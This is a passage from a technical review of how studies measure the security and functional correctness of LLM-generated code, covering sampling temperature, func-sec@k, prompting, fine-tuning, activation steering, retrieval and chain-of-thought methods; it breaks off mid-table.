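Suppose a model must choose between a safe and an unsafe function, and picks the safe one 10% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.8, it would pick the safe one about 6% of the time. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one safe choice would be 65% at the higher temperature and 46% at the lower. If the model picked the safe function more than half the time, a higher temperature would produce more insecure programs.

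In Santos de Moura and colleagues' study, GPT-5's higher required temperature is unlikely to explain much of OpenAI's improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran at 0.8 and still showed most of that improvement. The three-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is small enough that temperature may have contributed to it. In their main comparison, Peng and colleagues tried four temperatures and reported each model's best result, which treats the models equally but inflates all their scores.

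A temperature of 0 should make a model give the same answer each time. Lunghi and colleagues found that it did for models they ran on their own hardware but not for models they reached through an online service, so they ran each of the online models three times and averaged the results.

### The number of attempts

Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and Peng and colleagues' results for func-sec@k favour a different one depending on *k*:

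| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.6% | 52.1% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.2% | 53.7% | 64.4% |

The ranking can change with the number of attempts when one model succeeds reliably on fewer tasks and the other succeeds occasionally on more. With two tasks, a model that solves the first 80% of the time and the second never has a func-sec@1 of 40%, and more attempts can't raise its score above 50%. A model that solves each task 30% of the time scores 30% with one attempt but 97% with ten. The smaller Llama is the better choice for someone who takes the first answer, and the larger one for someone who can generate many programs and test them all.

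Studies also differ in how many programs they draw for each task, and *SoK* drew only one. With one program for each of *T* tasks and a true success rate of *p*, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}$$

A rate of 60% on CWEval's 119 tasks has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. In *SoK*, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote working and secure programs for 72 tasks, GPT-5 nano for 70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 66. These differences are too small to rank the models from the scores alone. Generating more programs per task would reduce the effect of random variation in the models' output, but would not show how the models do on other tasks.

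### Model versions and published tasks

A model's name often covers several versions. Santos de Moura and colleagues date GPT-4o to May 2024, but the results they reused from Peng and colleagues came from the 6 August version. The improvement they measured for OpenAI's flagships therefore took 23 months, not 26. Cannavale and colleagues used the November version of GPT-4o. *Broken by Default* (2026), a study of 3,500 programs from seven models, lists models under undated names such as `gpt-4o`, which the maker can reassign to a newer version, so anyone repeating the test can't be sure of using the same model. Versions can differ noticeably. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a comparison of GPT-4 in March and June 2023 that found both improvements and declines on other kinds of task.

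Later model versions may also have been trained on CWEval's published tasks. New tasks would test this better than the log injection results do, because a model that had memorised the old tasks should do worse on new ones of equal difficulty. RiskyPy's method produces a usable task for about five US cents, so researchers could make a new set after every major release. However, these tasks lack the hand-written functional and security tests that make CWEval's verdicts reliable.

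### Pairing results by task

Some tasks are much harder than others, so a comparison is more precise when it looks at how two models, or two prompts, did on each task. *SoK* does this for a prompt that reminded GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini of security. On CWEval, 20 tasks went from failing the security test to passing it, and 6 went the other way. If the reminder had no effect, each of these 26 tasks would have been equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of a split at least this uneven is

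$$2\sum_{i=0}^{6}\binom{26}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{26}\approx 0.009$$

This is strong evidence that the reminder made a difference. The number of programs that both worked and were secure also rose, from 72 to 86. A test that treated those as two unrelated groups of 119 would give a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Several programs for the same task are not independent evidence. Santos de Moura and colleagues have 11,900 programs per model but only 119 tasks, so they grouped the results by task in their statistical analysis. A study that treated every program as independent would find statistically significant differences far too often.

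### What *SoK* says about benchmark design

*SoK* finds that most benchmarks still use short tasks, test for one weakness at a time and rely on static analysis, and that Python is the dominant language. It recommends reporting three figures together: the share of programs that work, the share that work and are secure, and the secure share of working programs. In the invented example, these would be 90%, 63% and 70% for A and 40%, 32% and 80% for B, showing that A produces more programs that are both working and secure, even though a larger share of B's working programs are secure. For web applications, *SoK* avoids a separate security score because a server that never starts would count as secure when attacks on it fail.

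It also argues that a failed security test doesn't show why the model failed. The model may not know the relevant rule, may not notice that it applies, or may apply it badly. To test knowledge separately from practice, the group wrote 6,382 questions based on 456 rules from the OWASP and CERT secure coding guidelines. Qwen2.5 14B scored 90.6% on the questions and GPT-5 nano 90.5%, but on CWEval they wrote working, secure programs for only 41.2% and 58.8% of the tasks. Across ten models, those that scored higher on the questions tended to write working, secure code more often (a rank correlation of 0.71). But nine of the ten scored between 88% and 92%, so the questions are a poor substitute for a coding test.

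The group also had language models judge whether working programs contained the expected defence. In 1,100 cases the attack failed although the judges did not find that defence, and in 287 the attack succeeded although they found it. The judges are imperfect, matching a human's overall verdicts about 82% of the time, but a benchmark that requires a particular defence will still reject many programs that withstand the attack. This is a reason to doubt DualGauge's instruction to fail programs that have no explicit protection.

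### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Find the share of programs that worked. A security score without it can't rank models.
- Check whether an attack, a scanner, a language model or a person judged security, and whether the same judge helped to select the tasks or repair the code.
- Read a sample prompt for hints, in either direction.
- Compare the output limits and temperatures, and ask how many answers the limit cut off.
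- Use results for *k* = 1 if you would accept the first answer, and for a larger *k* only if you can test every attempt for security.
- Look for dated model versions, and compare those dates with the date the tasks became public.
- Count tasks, not programs, and prefer statistics that pair the results by task.

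## Whether security measures cost working code

Making code safer can stop it from working correctly. The list of allowed characters that blocked log injection in the login function also changed how the function logged `anna@example.org`. Escaping only line breaks would have blocked the attack without changing the address. CWEval's secure reference solutions likewise show that each of its tasks can be solved with code that is both functional and secure.

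Asking, training or steering a model to write safer code may make that code less likely to work. In a true trade-off, func@1 falls while func-sec@1 rises. If both fall, the security measure has made the model worse, even if a scanner finds fewer flaws in its code.

### Asking for secure code

The cheapest measure is a sentence in the prompt. Peng and colleagues' added sentence, which told the model to write secure code without vulnerabilities, had these effects on CWEval at *k* = 1:

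| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4% → 75.2% | 44.5% → 48.2% | 59% → 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73.8% → 71.6% | 43.2% → 47.1% | 59% → 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% → 68.2% | 35.3% → 36.2% | 50% → 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.8% → 65.8% | 39.6% → 36.9% | 55% → 56% |

The three closed models lost little function and wrote more code that was both working and secure. The sentence made Llama, the only open-weight model in the test, worse on both counts on the first attempt. With 50 attempts, Llama still solved 92% of the tasks, and the share of tasks for which it wrote at least one working and secure solution (func-sec@50) rose from 61.8% to 65.9%.

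*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed security prompt on seven closed models, each given 185 Python tasks. The prompt included instructions to validate all inputs, avoid `eval` and clean external data. Of the 1,295 programs generated with each prompt, 1,194 worked with the standard prompt and 1,189 with the security prompt. No model's change was statistically significant, and the largest was a 2.7-percentage-point increase for GPT-4o.

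The instruction did make every model's code longer and more complex, which means more work to review and maintain it. On the 120 tasks that all the models solved with both prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs grew from an average of 20.5 logical lines to 32.3, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 18.0 to 35.9.

CodeAssay may understate the loss of working code, though, because the models saw nearly half of the functional tests and had one chance to repair a program that failed them. Only 15 of the tasks were about cryptography, authentication or access tokens. The benchmark has no security tests, and warnings from Bandit and Semgrep did not fall consistently. The results suggest that asking for security reduces the functional correctness of ordinary code only slightly, but not that it makes such code safer.

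In an earlier version of the experiment, a token limit made the security prompt appear to reduce the amount of working code. Five of the models could write at most 1,024 tokens per answer, and 36 answers were unusable. When Siddeeq and colleagues raised the limit to 16,384, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score with the security prompt rose from 83.8% to 91.4%, the same as with the standard prompt.

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, found a loss that a token limit does not explain. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 CWEval tasks, five times each. One prompt told the agent to check that its code compiled and behaved as specified. The other asked for code that was both functional and secure. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of programs:

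| | Function prompt | Security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 208 | 211 |
| Working but insecure | 18 | 2 |
| Broken | 14 | 27 |

The security prompt nearly eliminated programs that worked but could be attacked, but it produced almost as many additional broken ones. That is an improvement for a developer who tests only function, because those tests can catch broken programs but miss vulnerabilities. The security prompt also lacked the other prompt's explicit instruction to check the code's behavior, which may account for some of the additional broken programs.

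Asking for security can reduce the share of working programs much more when a model continues code than when it follows instructions. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) put a comment emphasising security before the code that StarCoder2 7B had to complete. The share of working programs fell from 73.0% to 19.6%, while the share that scanners rated secure rose from 61.3% to 81.7%. The researchers read the output and found that models given this comment often wrote only more comments.

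### Fine-tuning on secure code

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. SafeCoder fine-tunes models on vulnerable programs and their repaired versions, together with general examples of following instructions. The SafeCoder paper measures functional correctness on ordinary coding benchmarks and security on a separate set of tasks. After fine-tuning with SafeCoder, CodeLlama 7B wrote much more secure code with no apparent loss of functional correctness.

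Peng and colleagues then tested the same model for function and security on the same CWEval tasks:

| Measure | CodeLlama 7B | With SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| func@1 | 30.8% | 15.4% |
| func-sec@1 | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| func@50 | 81.7% | 41.8% |
| func-sec@50 | 58.4% | 24.2% |

SafeCoder halved the amount of working code, and the secure share of that code rose only from 45% to 48%. Allowing fifty attempts made up the loss for Llama with the security sentence, but not for SafeCoder. The fine-tuned model seems to have lost the ability to do many of the tasks.

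Peng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid security-sensitive operations. Ordinary coding benchmarks consist mostly of algorithmic puzzles that do not require opening a file or starting another program, so a model that avoids those operations keeps its functional score. It also does well on a separate security test, because code that never opens a file cannot have a file-access vulnerability. Only a test that requires the operation and checks both function and security can detect this avoidance.

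Wendlinger and colleagues confirmed the loss on CWEval, using a lower temperature. SafeCoder cut CodeLlama's func@1 from 40.5% to 8.8% and Mistral 7B's from 40.4% to 25.5%, and func-sec@1 fell for both models. On CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts that uses scanners to judge security, Mistral's func@1 fell from 73.2% to 65.6%, but its func-sec@1 rose from 44.2% to 49.0%. This is a true trade-off, but CodeGuard+ is a favorable test for SafeCoder because it grew out of an early version of SafeCoder's dataset.

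*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) presents SecCoderX, a training method that rewards a model for code that is both functional and secure. The paper reports that SecCoderX improved security without making the code less functional. Earlier methods lowered a combined score for security and function by 14% to 54%.

*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights directly. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, which researchers can scale and add to the original model. Across six models, the method raised the share of programs on CodeGuard+ that both worked and were secure by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points. That share can rise even if fewer programs work overall, so the gain alone does not rule out some loss of function.

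### Techniques that deleted the risky code

The most detailed account of how function gets lost comes from Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, which they later retitled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*. They tested SafeCoder and three other techniques:

- SVEN, an earlier method from SafeCoder's developers, trains a set of vectors that go in front of the prompt and push the model towards secure code.
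- CodeGuard+, which shares its name with the benchmark, changes how the model picks tokens so that it favors safe elements such as `snprintf`.
- PromSec scans the code, repairs it with a second neural network and has the model turn the repaired code into a new prompt. It repeats this until the scanner finds nothing.

Only PromSec works with closed models, because the other methods need access to the model's weights or token selection. Dai and colleagues used seven models and more than 2,300 Python tasks with functional tests, and counted a program as secure if none of three scanners flagged it. On the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, a general coding benchmark, PromSec reduced the share of programs that worked from 50.8% to 31.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 60.4% to 46.2% for GPT-4o. The share that both worked and were free of warnings also fell, from 32.2% to 24.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 37.7% to 35.6%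 for GPT-4o.

Open-weight models did no better. PromSec cut the combined score of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder on BigCodeBench by more than half, and SVEN and SafeCoder did the same to CodeLlama's functional score on the other set of tasks. CodeGuard+ was a partial exception, since three models wrote more working code with it on BigCodeBench. But it had an advantage, because the researchers chose its rules after scanning the unmodified model's answers to the same tasks.

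To find out what had gone wrong, Dai and colleagues examined programs by DeepSeek-Coder. The unmodified model had written about 146 programs on BigCodeBench that worked but triggered a warning. The table shows how many of these each technique made free of warnings but broken, and what the researchers found when they read them:

| Technique | Free of warnings but broken | Risky code removed | Nonsense or unrelated code |
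|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 | 6 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 | 6 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 | 5 |

In 143 of these 183 cases, the technique removed the flaw by removing the code that contained it. Some of the output was nonsense, such as programs that repeated the word "task" over and over. Most of the remaining cases lacked an import or were otherwise incomplete, and in eight cases the scanners had missed a flaw that was still there.

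The techniques also broke code that needed no repair. Between 9% and 84% of the BigCodeBench programs that had worked and had no warnings stopped working, depending on the model and the technique. Some of this may be chance, because an unmodified model can also succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so the fall in overall scores is better evidence of harm.

Some of the broken programs were nearly right. Dai and colleagues proposed a score called SAFE that gives partial credit:

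$$\text{SAFE}=s\cdot\frac{e^{c}-1}{e-1}$$

Here *s* is 1 for a program without warnings and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the share of functional tests it passes. A program without warnings that passes half of its tests scores 0.38. GPT-4o's average was 0.479 without PromSec and 0.477 with it. Using PromSec with GPT-4o would therefore make almost no difference to a developer willing to finish incomplete programs.

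*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* also found that 46% of SVEN's output, 37% of SafeCoder's and 60% of PromSec's did not run properly. The study did not run the unmodified models on these tasks, so it does not show how many of these failures the techniques caused.

### Retrieving advice about weaknesses

A retrieval system searches a collection for entries that resemble the task and adds them to the prompt. Al Mamun and Uddin gave models the five CWE entries closest to each task, together with a general instruction to write secure code. They drew five programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks:

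| Model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 70.9% → 71.3% | 49.9% → 67.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.1% → 73.9% | 53.6% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 70.4% → 67.4% | 48.6% → 52.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 76.5% → 65.4% | 54.6% → 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7% → 89.6% | 81.2% → 86.6% |

The four open-weight models lost an average of 3.5 points of function, but Qwen3-Coder accounted for most of that loss. The two general-purpose open-weight models wrote much more secure code with almost no loss of function, and Sonnet, the only closed model, improved in both security and function.

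One of Qwen3-Coder's failures shows how the loss happens. The task was to store user-provided values in the headers of a web response, which is open to response splitting. Without help, the model stored any value, including one with line breaks. With the CWE entries, it usually wrote a check that was too strict. The functions below show the same difference in Python:

```python
import re

def set_language_strict(headers, value):
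    if re.fullmatch(r"[a-zA-Z]{2,3}(-[a-zA-Z]{2})?", value):
        headers["Accept-Language"] = value

def set_language_targeted(headers, value):
    if "\r" not in value and "\n" not in value:
        headers["Accept-Language"] = value
```

Both functions block the attack, but the first accepts only a single language, such as `en-US`, and rejects `en-US, en;q=0.9`, a valid list of languages in order of preference. Four of the model's five programs failed this way.

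The kind of advice also affects whether the code works. CodeGuarder, another retrieval method, gives models explanations of past vulnerabilities with examples of vulnerable and repaired code. It lowered the share of working programs for all five models. Even Sonnet's share fell from 84.7% to 72.8%, and its share of programs that were both working and secure fell from 81.2% to 69.6%.

Al Mamun and Uddin's system, SecGent, avoids most of the loss. It uses a language model to generate a hypothetical insecure solution to the task, then searches the CWE list for entries that match it. The weakness that CWEval tests, or a close relative, appears among the top five entries for 89% of tasks, compared with 47% when the search uses only the task description. SecGent also instructs the model to preserve the required behavior. With these changes, 75.6% of Qwen3-Coder's programs worked, about as many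 as without any advice, and 65.0% both worked and were secure. The experiment does not separate the effect of better entries from that of the extra instruction.

SecGent then tests each program and asks the model to repair failures. It writes one functional test and one security test before the code is written, and it keeps a repair only if one result improves and the other gets no worse. Recursive criticism and improvement (RCI) has no such safeguard. Across the five models, SecGent's repairs made 71 more programs both working and secure, mainly by restoring function, since 66 of the 71 had not worked before.

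Tests written by a model can be wrong. Eleven repairs broke programs that had been working and secure. In one case, the task was to list the contents of a directory, but a mistaken test expected the list to include the directory's own name. The model's repair added a made-up entry with that name.

### Steering a model's internal activations

A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Wendlinger and colleagues looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to secure code. They showed a model a secure and an insecure version of the same program, labelled A and B, and recorded the activations at one layer after adding each possible answer. The security direction *v* is the average difference over *N* pairs, and steering adds a multiple of it to the activations *a* while the model writes:

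$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{secure}}-a_i^{\text{insecure}}\right),\qquad a\leftarrow a+\alpha v$$

Fifty pairs of Python programs were enough to find the direction, which the researchers also used for other languages. They found that a model's activations often pointed in the insecure direction as it was writing a security flaw.

The results on CodeGuard+ with α = 1 were:

| Model | Working | Working and secure |
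|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% → 53.1% | 33.0% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% → 78.8% | 49.7% → 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2% → 76.5% | 44.2% → 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3% → 84.4% | 52.8% → 60.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1% → 65.7% | 42.1% → 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0% → 72.9% | 45.5% → 46.4% |

Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models can improve in both security and function, while code specialists usually lose function when they gain security. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. Of the three specialists, only CodeLlama clearly lost function, and DeepSeek-Coder had the largest gains of any model.

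Most of the gains in working code disappeared on CWEval, where only Llama 3.1 still improved, from 33.3% to 37.2%. Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder changed by less than a percentage point, and CodeLlama fell by 1.6 points. The share of code that was both working and secure rose by 1 to 3 points for all four models. Gentle steering therefore does little harm to function and improves security only slightly.

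When the researchers increased the steering strength α for Llama 3.1 up to 3, fewer programs worked, while the share that scanners classified as secure rose.

### Which costs are real

Retrieval produced the clearest trade-off with Qwen3-Coder, which wrote less working code but more code that was both working and secure. The security prompt in Claude Code had a similar effect, but the gain was only three programs out of 240. Writing secure code does not seem to require these losses, since SecGent recovered nearly all of the working code that Qwen3-Coder lost.

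SafeCoder on CodeLlama and PromSec on the GPT models reduced both the amount of working code and the amount of code that was working and secure, so neither result was a trade-off. The apparent security gains were artefacts of testing security and functionality on separate test sets and of using scanners that pass code with the risky part missing. In CodeAssay, the apparent loss of working code was an artefact.

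Developers who use closed models can't steer them or apply methods such as SVEN, but they can write prompts, retrieve advice and run tests. Simply asking these models for secure code usually improves security modestly, with little loss of functionality. A sensible way to limit that loss is to also tell the model to preserve the required behavior, and then run functional tests.

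## What step-by-step prompts do to the security of code

ChatGPT could often explain the flaw in a program it had just written, which suggests that models encode more security knowledge than they apply when writing code. Chain-of-thought prompting might help models apply that knowledge by having them reason through a task before writing code. The technique helps with arithmetic and logic problems. Its effect on security is harder to measure because most of the prompts researchers have tested under this name also mention security, and that mention alone can change the code.

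### Steps, the word "secure" and lists of weaknesses

A programmer asking a model for the function that logs failed logins could add an instruction to think step by step, the word "secure", or a list of weaknesses to avoid that includes log injection. Each addition can work without the others. For example, a model could follow the list without any visible planning. If it is told only to think step by step, it might plan the wording of the log message and never consider that an attacker could choose the user name.

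Studies often combine them. The template that Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, tested has two prompts:

1. The first says "Generate secure Python code for the following", gives the task, and adds "Let's think step by step". The model replies with its reasoning.
2. The second repeats all of that, including the model's reasoning, and ends with "Therefore the python code is". The model then writes the program.

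This template adds both steps and the word "secure" to the bare task, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the steps. The template has to be compared with a single prompt that asks for secure code without mentioning steps.

### Tests on GPT-3 to GPT-4o

Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, made the first systematic comparison of such prompts. They searched the literature and found 15 suitable techniques in 13 papers, only two of which had tried their technique on code. They turned a selection into seven templates and tested these on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 150 tasks from LLMSecEval, a set of plain-language descriptions based on Pearce and colleagues' Copilot scenarios. Most of the programs were in Python, and they checked security mainly with Bandit, supplemented by CodeQL.

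The most effective technique was RCI, in which the model reviews and rewrites its own finished code. Chain-of-thought prompting helped less. But Bruni and colleagues point out that the experiment used one program per task at a temperature of 0, without the randomness that an ordinary ChatGPT user gets. We therefore can't tell whether a template changed how often a model makes mistakes or only changed its answer on that one attempt.

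Bruni and colleagues therefore drew 10 programs for each of 202 Python tasks, at the default temperature of 1. They took the tasks from LLMSecEval and SecurityEval. A program counted as vulnerable only if both Semgrep and CodeQL found the weakness that its task was likely to provoke. The table shows the share of vulnerable programs, with a dash where they did not run the test:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
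|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 5.97% | 7.65% | 7.43% |
| Asks for secure code | 6.93% | 4.16% | – |
| Asks for secure code, step by step | 6.78% | 3.96% | – |
| Describes the likely weakness and says to avoid it | 7.33% | 5.50% | – |
| Tells the model it is a security-aware developer | 6.44% | 4.06% | 3.27% |
| Has the model review and rewrite its code once (RCI) | 4.50% | 3.86% | 2.62% |
| Asks for the weakness on purpose | 10.10% | 17.43% | 18.76% |

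For GPT-4o mini, the chain-of-thought template cut the share of vulnerable programs by 3.69 percentage points. A plain request for secure code cut it by 3.49 points, so the steps added 0.20. Out of 2,020 programs for each prompt, the scanners agreed that 84 were vulnerable with the plain request and 80 with the steps. Bruni and colleagues also ran the task alone twice, and found 7.33% of programs vulnerable with 10 programs per task and 7.65% with 100. The 0.32-point difference between those two runs is larger than the reduction from adding the steps.

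With GPT-4o mini, listing weaknesses in the prompt was less effective than including the word "secure". This is surprising because the list described the very weakness that the scanners would look for, which a programmer would rarely know.

GPT-3.5 wrote more vulnerable code with all these prompts except RCI. Bruni and colleagues suspect that its score with the task alone looks good because much of its code was incomplete. If asking for security also made GPT-3.5 write more complete programs, the scanners would have had more to flag. Bruni and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

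The scanners must have missed many unsafe programs, so the low percentages throughout do not show that the code was mostly safe. Even when Bruni and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to include the weakness, both scanners found it in only 17% of the programs, though some of the rest may have been safe despite the instruction. The request for secure code also looks less effective when every warning from either scanner is counted. GPT-4o mini's programs averaged 1.27 warnings with the bare task, 1.10 with the request and 1.11 with the steps, a fall of only 13% in both cases.

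Bruni and colleagues did not try chain-of-thought prompting on GPT-4o, their strongest model, because of the cost. The prompts they did test had a larger effect on stronger models, so chain-of-thought prompting might also have had a larger effect on GPT-4o.

### Clear and vague requests

In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report a larger benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. They wrote 165 small programming tasks, each in four versions that ranged from an expert's precise specification to a beginner's vague and partly contradictory request. None mentioned security. They gave every version to ten models, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and an automated check compared each program with an expert-written list of risks for the relevant weakness.

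The rates below are the share of programs that were vulnerable among those that did what the task asked, averaged over the ten models. Wang and colleagues label them func-sec@k, although they are conditional vulnerability rates.

| Type of weakness | Clear request | Clear, with steps | Vague request | Vague, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and similar (CWE-707) | 31.3% | 18.6% | 30.8% | 25.6% |
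| Missing or weak protection, such as poor encryption (CWE-693) | 31.9% | 24.9% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Access control (CWE-284) | 13.6% | 13.4% | 49.8% | 43.4% |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions (CWE-703) | 23.1% | 27.5% | 58.6% | 49.8% |

Step-by-step prompts helped most against injection, where the safe solution is usually a known pattern that the model only has to apply. When the request was clear, they had no effect on access control flaws, and errors in handling unusual conditions became more common. Averaged over all eight types of vulnerability in the study, the rate fell from 18.6% to 16.6% for clear requests and from 33.8% to 28.9% for vague ones.

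These gains could come from security hints in the prompts rather than from thinking in steps. Wang and colleagues describe their chain-of-thought method as a series of questions. For a function that checks passwords, these include how to protect the inputs and how to prevent timing attacks. Such questions give the model security requirements that the prompts without steps lacked. The study can't separate the two effects because it didn't test steps without the security questions, or the questions without the steps.

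For access control, a clear request mattered far more than adding steps. With a vague request and steps, 43% of the working programs were still insecure, compared with 14% for a clear request without steps. A beginner who asks for a page where "users can see their orders" has not said that users mustn't see other people's orders. Working step by step does not add that rule unless the model infers it.

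### Adding a list of weaknesses to the steps

Two 2026 papers from overlapping teams at Birzeit University and the University of Central Florida put security knowledge into the steps themselves. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of CWE entries. A model first sorts the task into categories such as databases or cryptography. The prompt then lists the weaknesses in those categories and takes the model through five steps: understand the problem, consider the security requirements, write the code, review it line by line, and produce a corrected version. The researchers call this weaknesses-aware chain-of-thought, or WA-0CoT.

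Their experiment is unusually useful because they also ran the same five steps without the list. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 200 tasks in C, C++, Java and Python, with one program per combination. That makes 4,000 programs per prompt. SonarQube, a static analysis tool, looked for vulnerabilities, and two engineers reviewed a sample of its findings. Adding up the results for all models and languages gives:

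| Prompt | Lines of code | Programs with a finding | Findings | Findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 123,194 | 161 | 202 | 1.64 |
| Asks for secure code | 133,314 | 175 | 241 | 1.81 |
| Five steps | 136,284 | 181 | 228 | 1.67 |
| Five steps and the list (WA-0CoT) | 147,057 | 203 | 258 | 1.75 |

Neither the steps nor the list reduced the number of findings. The most elaborate prompt led to the most findings, but it also produced 19% more code than the bare task, and counting findings per line removes most of the increase. The extra lines came largely from error handling, comments and splitting the work into more functions. A longer program with more flaws is still a worse result, though, because the user gets the whole program.

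Kharma and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the prompts. However, they ran the tests separately for each model and language, and only about eight of the 200 programs in a typical group had a finding, so the tests could have detected only a very large effect. WA-0CoT may do slight harm, and the totals show no sign that it helps.

The mix of weaknesses did change, most of all in Python. There, the list increased findings of RSA encryption without proper padding from 15 with the bare task to 25, while problems with password salting disappeared.

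### Adding instructions on how to avoid them

In the follow-up, *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, Kharma, Alkhanafseh and colleagues (2026) argue that a long list of weaknesses can overload a model, and that naming a weakness does not specify what to write instead. Their new method, mitigation-aware chain-of-thought (MA-CoT), replaces the earlier list with concrete remedies. For a task that involves encryption, for example, the prompt recommends a specific modern cipher, a specific way to derive keys from passwords, and a secure source of random numbers. It also includes general rules for all code and a checklist for the programming language.

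They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 200 tasks and on LLMSecEval, in C, Java and Python. SonarQube again counted the vulnerabilities, and two security researchers reviewed its findings. The last column leaves out the Java programs that Claude wrote for LLMSecEval:

| Prompt | 200 tasks | LLMSecEval | LLMSecEval without Claude's Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 92 | 73 | 27 |
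| Asks for secure code | 100 | 54 | 26 |
| Steps | 98 | 34 | 28 |
| Steps and remedies (MA-CoT) | 39 | 4 | 2 |
| Remedies without steps | not tested | not tested | not tested |

MA-CoT cut the findings by 58% on the first set of tasks and by 95% on the second, LLMSecEval. The ordinary steps, which included one for identifying security considerations, made no difference on the first set. On LLMSecEval, findings fell by about half with these steps, but the whole improvement came from Claude's Java programs. Those programs had 46 findings when the prompt gave only the task, mostly uncaught errors in web code and passwords written into the program, and 6 with the steps. The other eight combinations of model and language had 27 findings in total without the steps and 28 with them.

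So most of the improvement came from the remedies, and the steps did little or nothing by themselves. The steps might still help a model apply the remedies, but this experiment can't show whether they do, because it had no prompt that gave the remedies without the steps. Al Mamun and Uddin's results suggest that the steps may be unnecessary, since two of their open-weight models wrote much more secure code when given relevant CWE entries and only a general instruction to write secure code. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers without being told to, so an instruction to do so may help it less than it would help an older model.

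WA-0CoT had 258 findings and MA-CoT had 39, but they were tested in separate experiments with different models. The WA-0CoT experiment also included two more models and a fourth language. The gap between the two counts is therefore not a fair measure of the effect of adding remedies to a list, and each method should be compared only with the other prompts in its own experiment.

#### Why steps raised the count in C

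In C, the steps increased the findings on the first set of tasks from 52 to 67. Kharma and colleagues argue that planning leads a model to add more parts to a program, and that without concrete guidance it builds some of them insecurely. The individual weaknesses partly support this. One of the additions was code to erase secrets from memory, like this function, written here for illustration:

```c
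#include <stdlib.h>
#include <string.h>

void discard_key(unsigned char *key, size_t length) {
    memset(key, 0, length);
    free(key);
}
```

The call to `memset` is meant to overwrite the key with zeros before the program frees the memory. Because nothing reads those zeros, an optimizing compiler may delete the call and leave the key in memory. This weakness, CWE-14, can be avoided by using a function that the compiler must not remove, such as `explicit_bzero`.

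The bare task led to no findings of this kind, the request for secure code to 7, the steps to 13, and MA-CoT to 9. These findings make the last three seem worse than they are, because a program that never tries to erase the key also leaves it in memory but contains no erasing call for SonarQube to flag.

Another increase, in file races (CWE-367), reflects a real danger. In a file race, a program checks a file and then opens it, and an attacker can swap the file in between. Findings rose from 5 with the bare task to 13 with the steps. But the plain request for secure code also led to 13, so planning does not explain the rise. Asking for security made the models add checks, some of them unsafe.

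All these counts include programs that may not have done what the task asked. A prompt could therefore also score well by leading a model to leave out the risky code, as several of the techniques that Dai and colleagues examined did.

### Cryptographic code in Rust

The clearest harm from step-by-step prompting was to how well the code worked. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder for Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt data with one of two standard methods. Both methods need a nonce, a number that the program must never use twice with the same key. Reusing one may let an attacker work out how the encrypted messages are related, or forge new ones.

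The chain-of-thought prompt had the model first answer three questions, including what the most critical security requirement is and how to generate keys and nonces safely. It then asked for the program. Each prompt produced 60 programs:

| Prompt | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|
| Task only | 21 (35%) |
| Security-focused, with a list of dos and don'ts | 17 (28%) |
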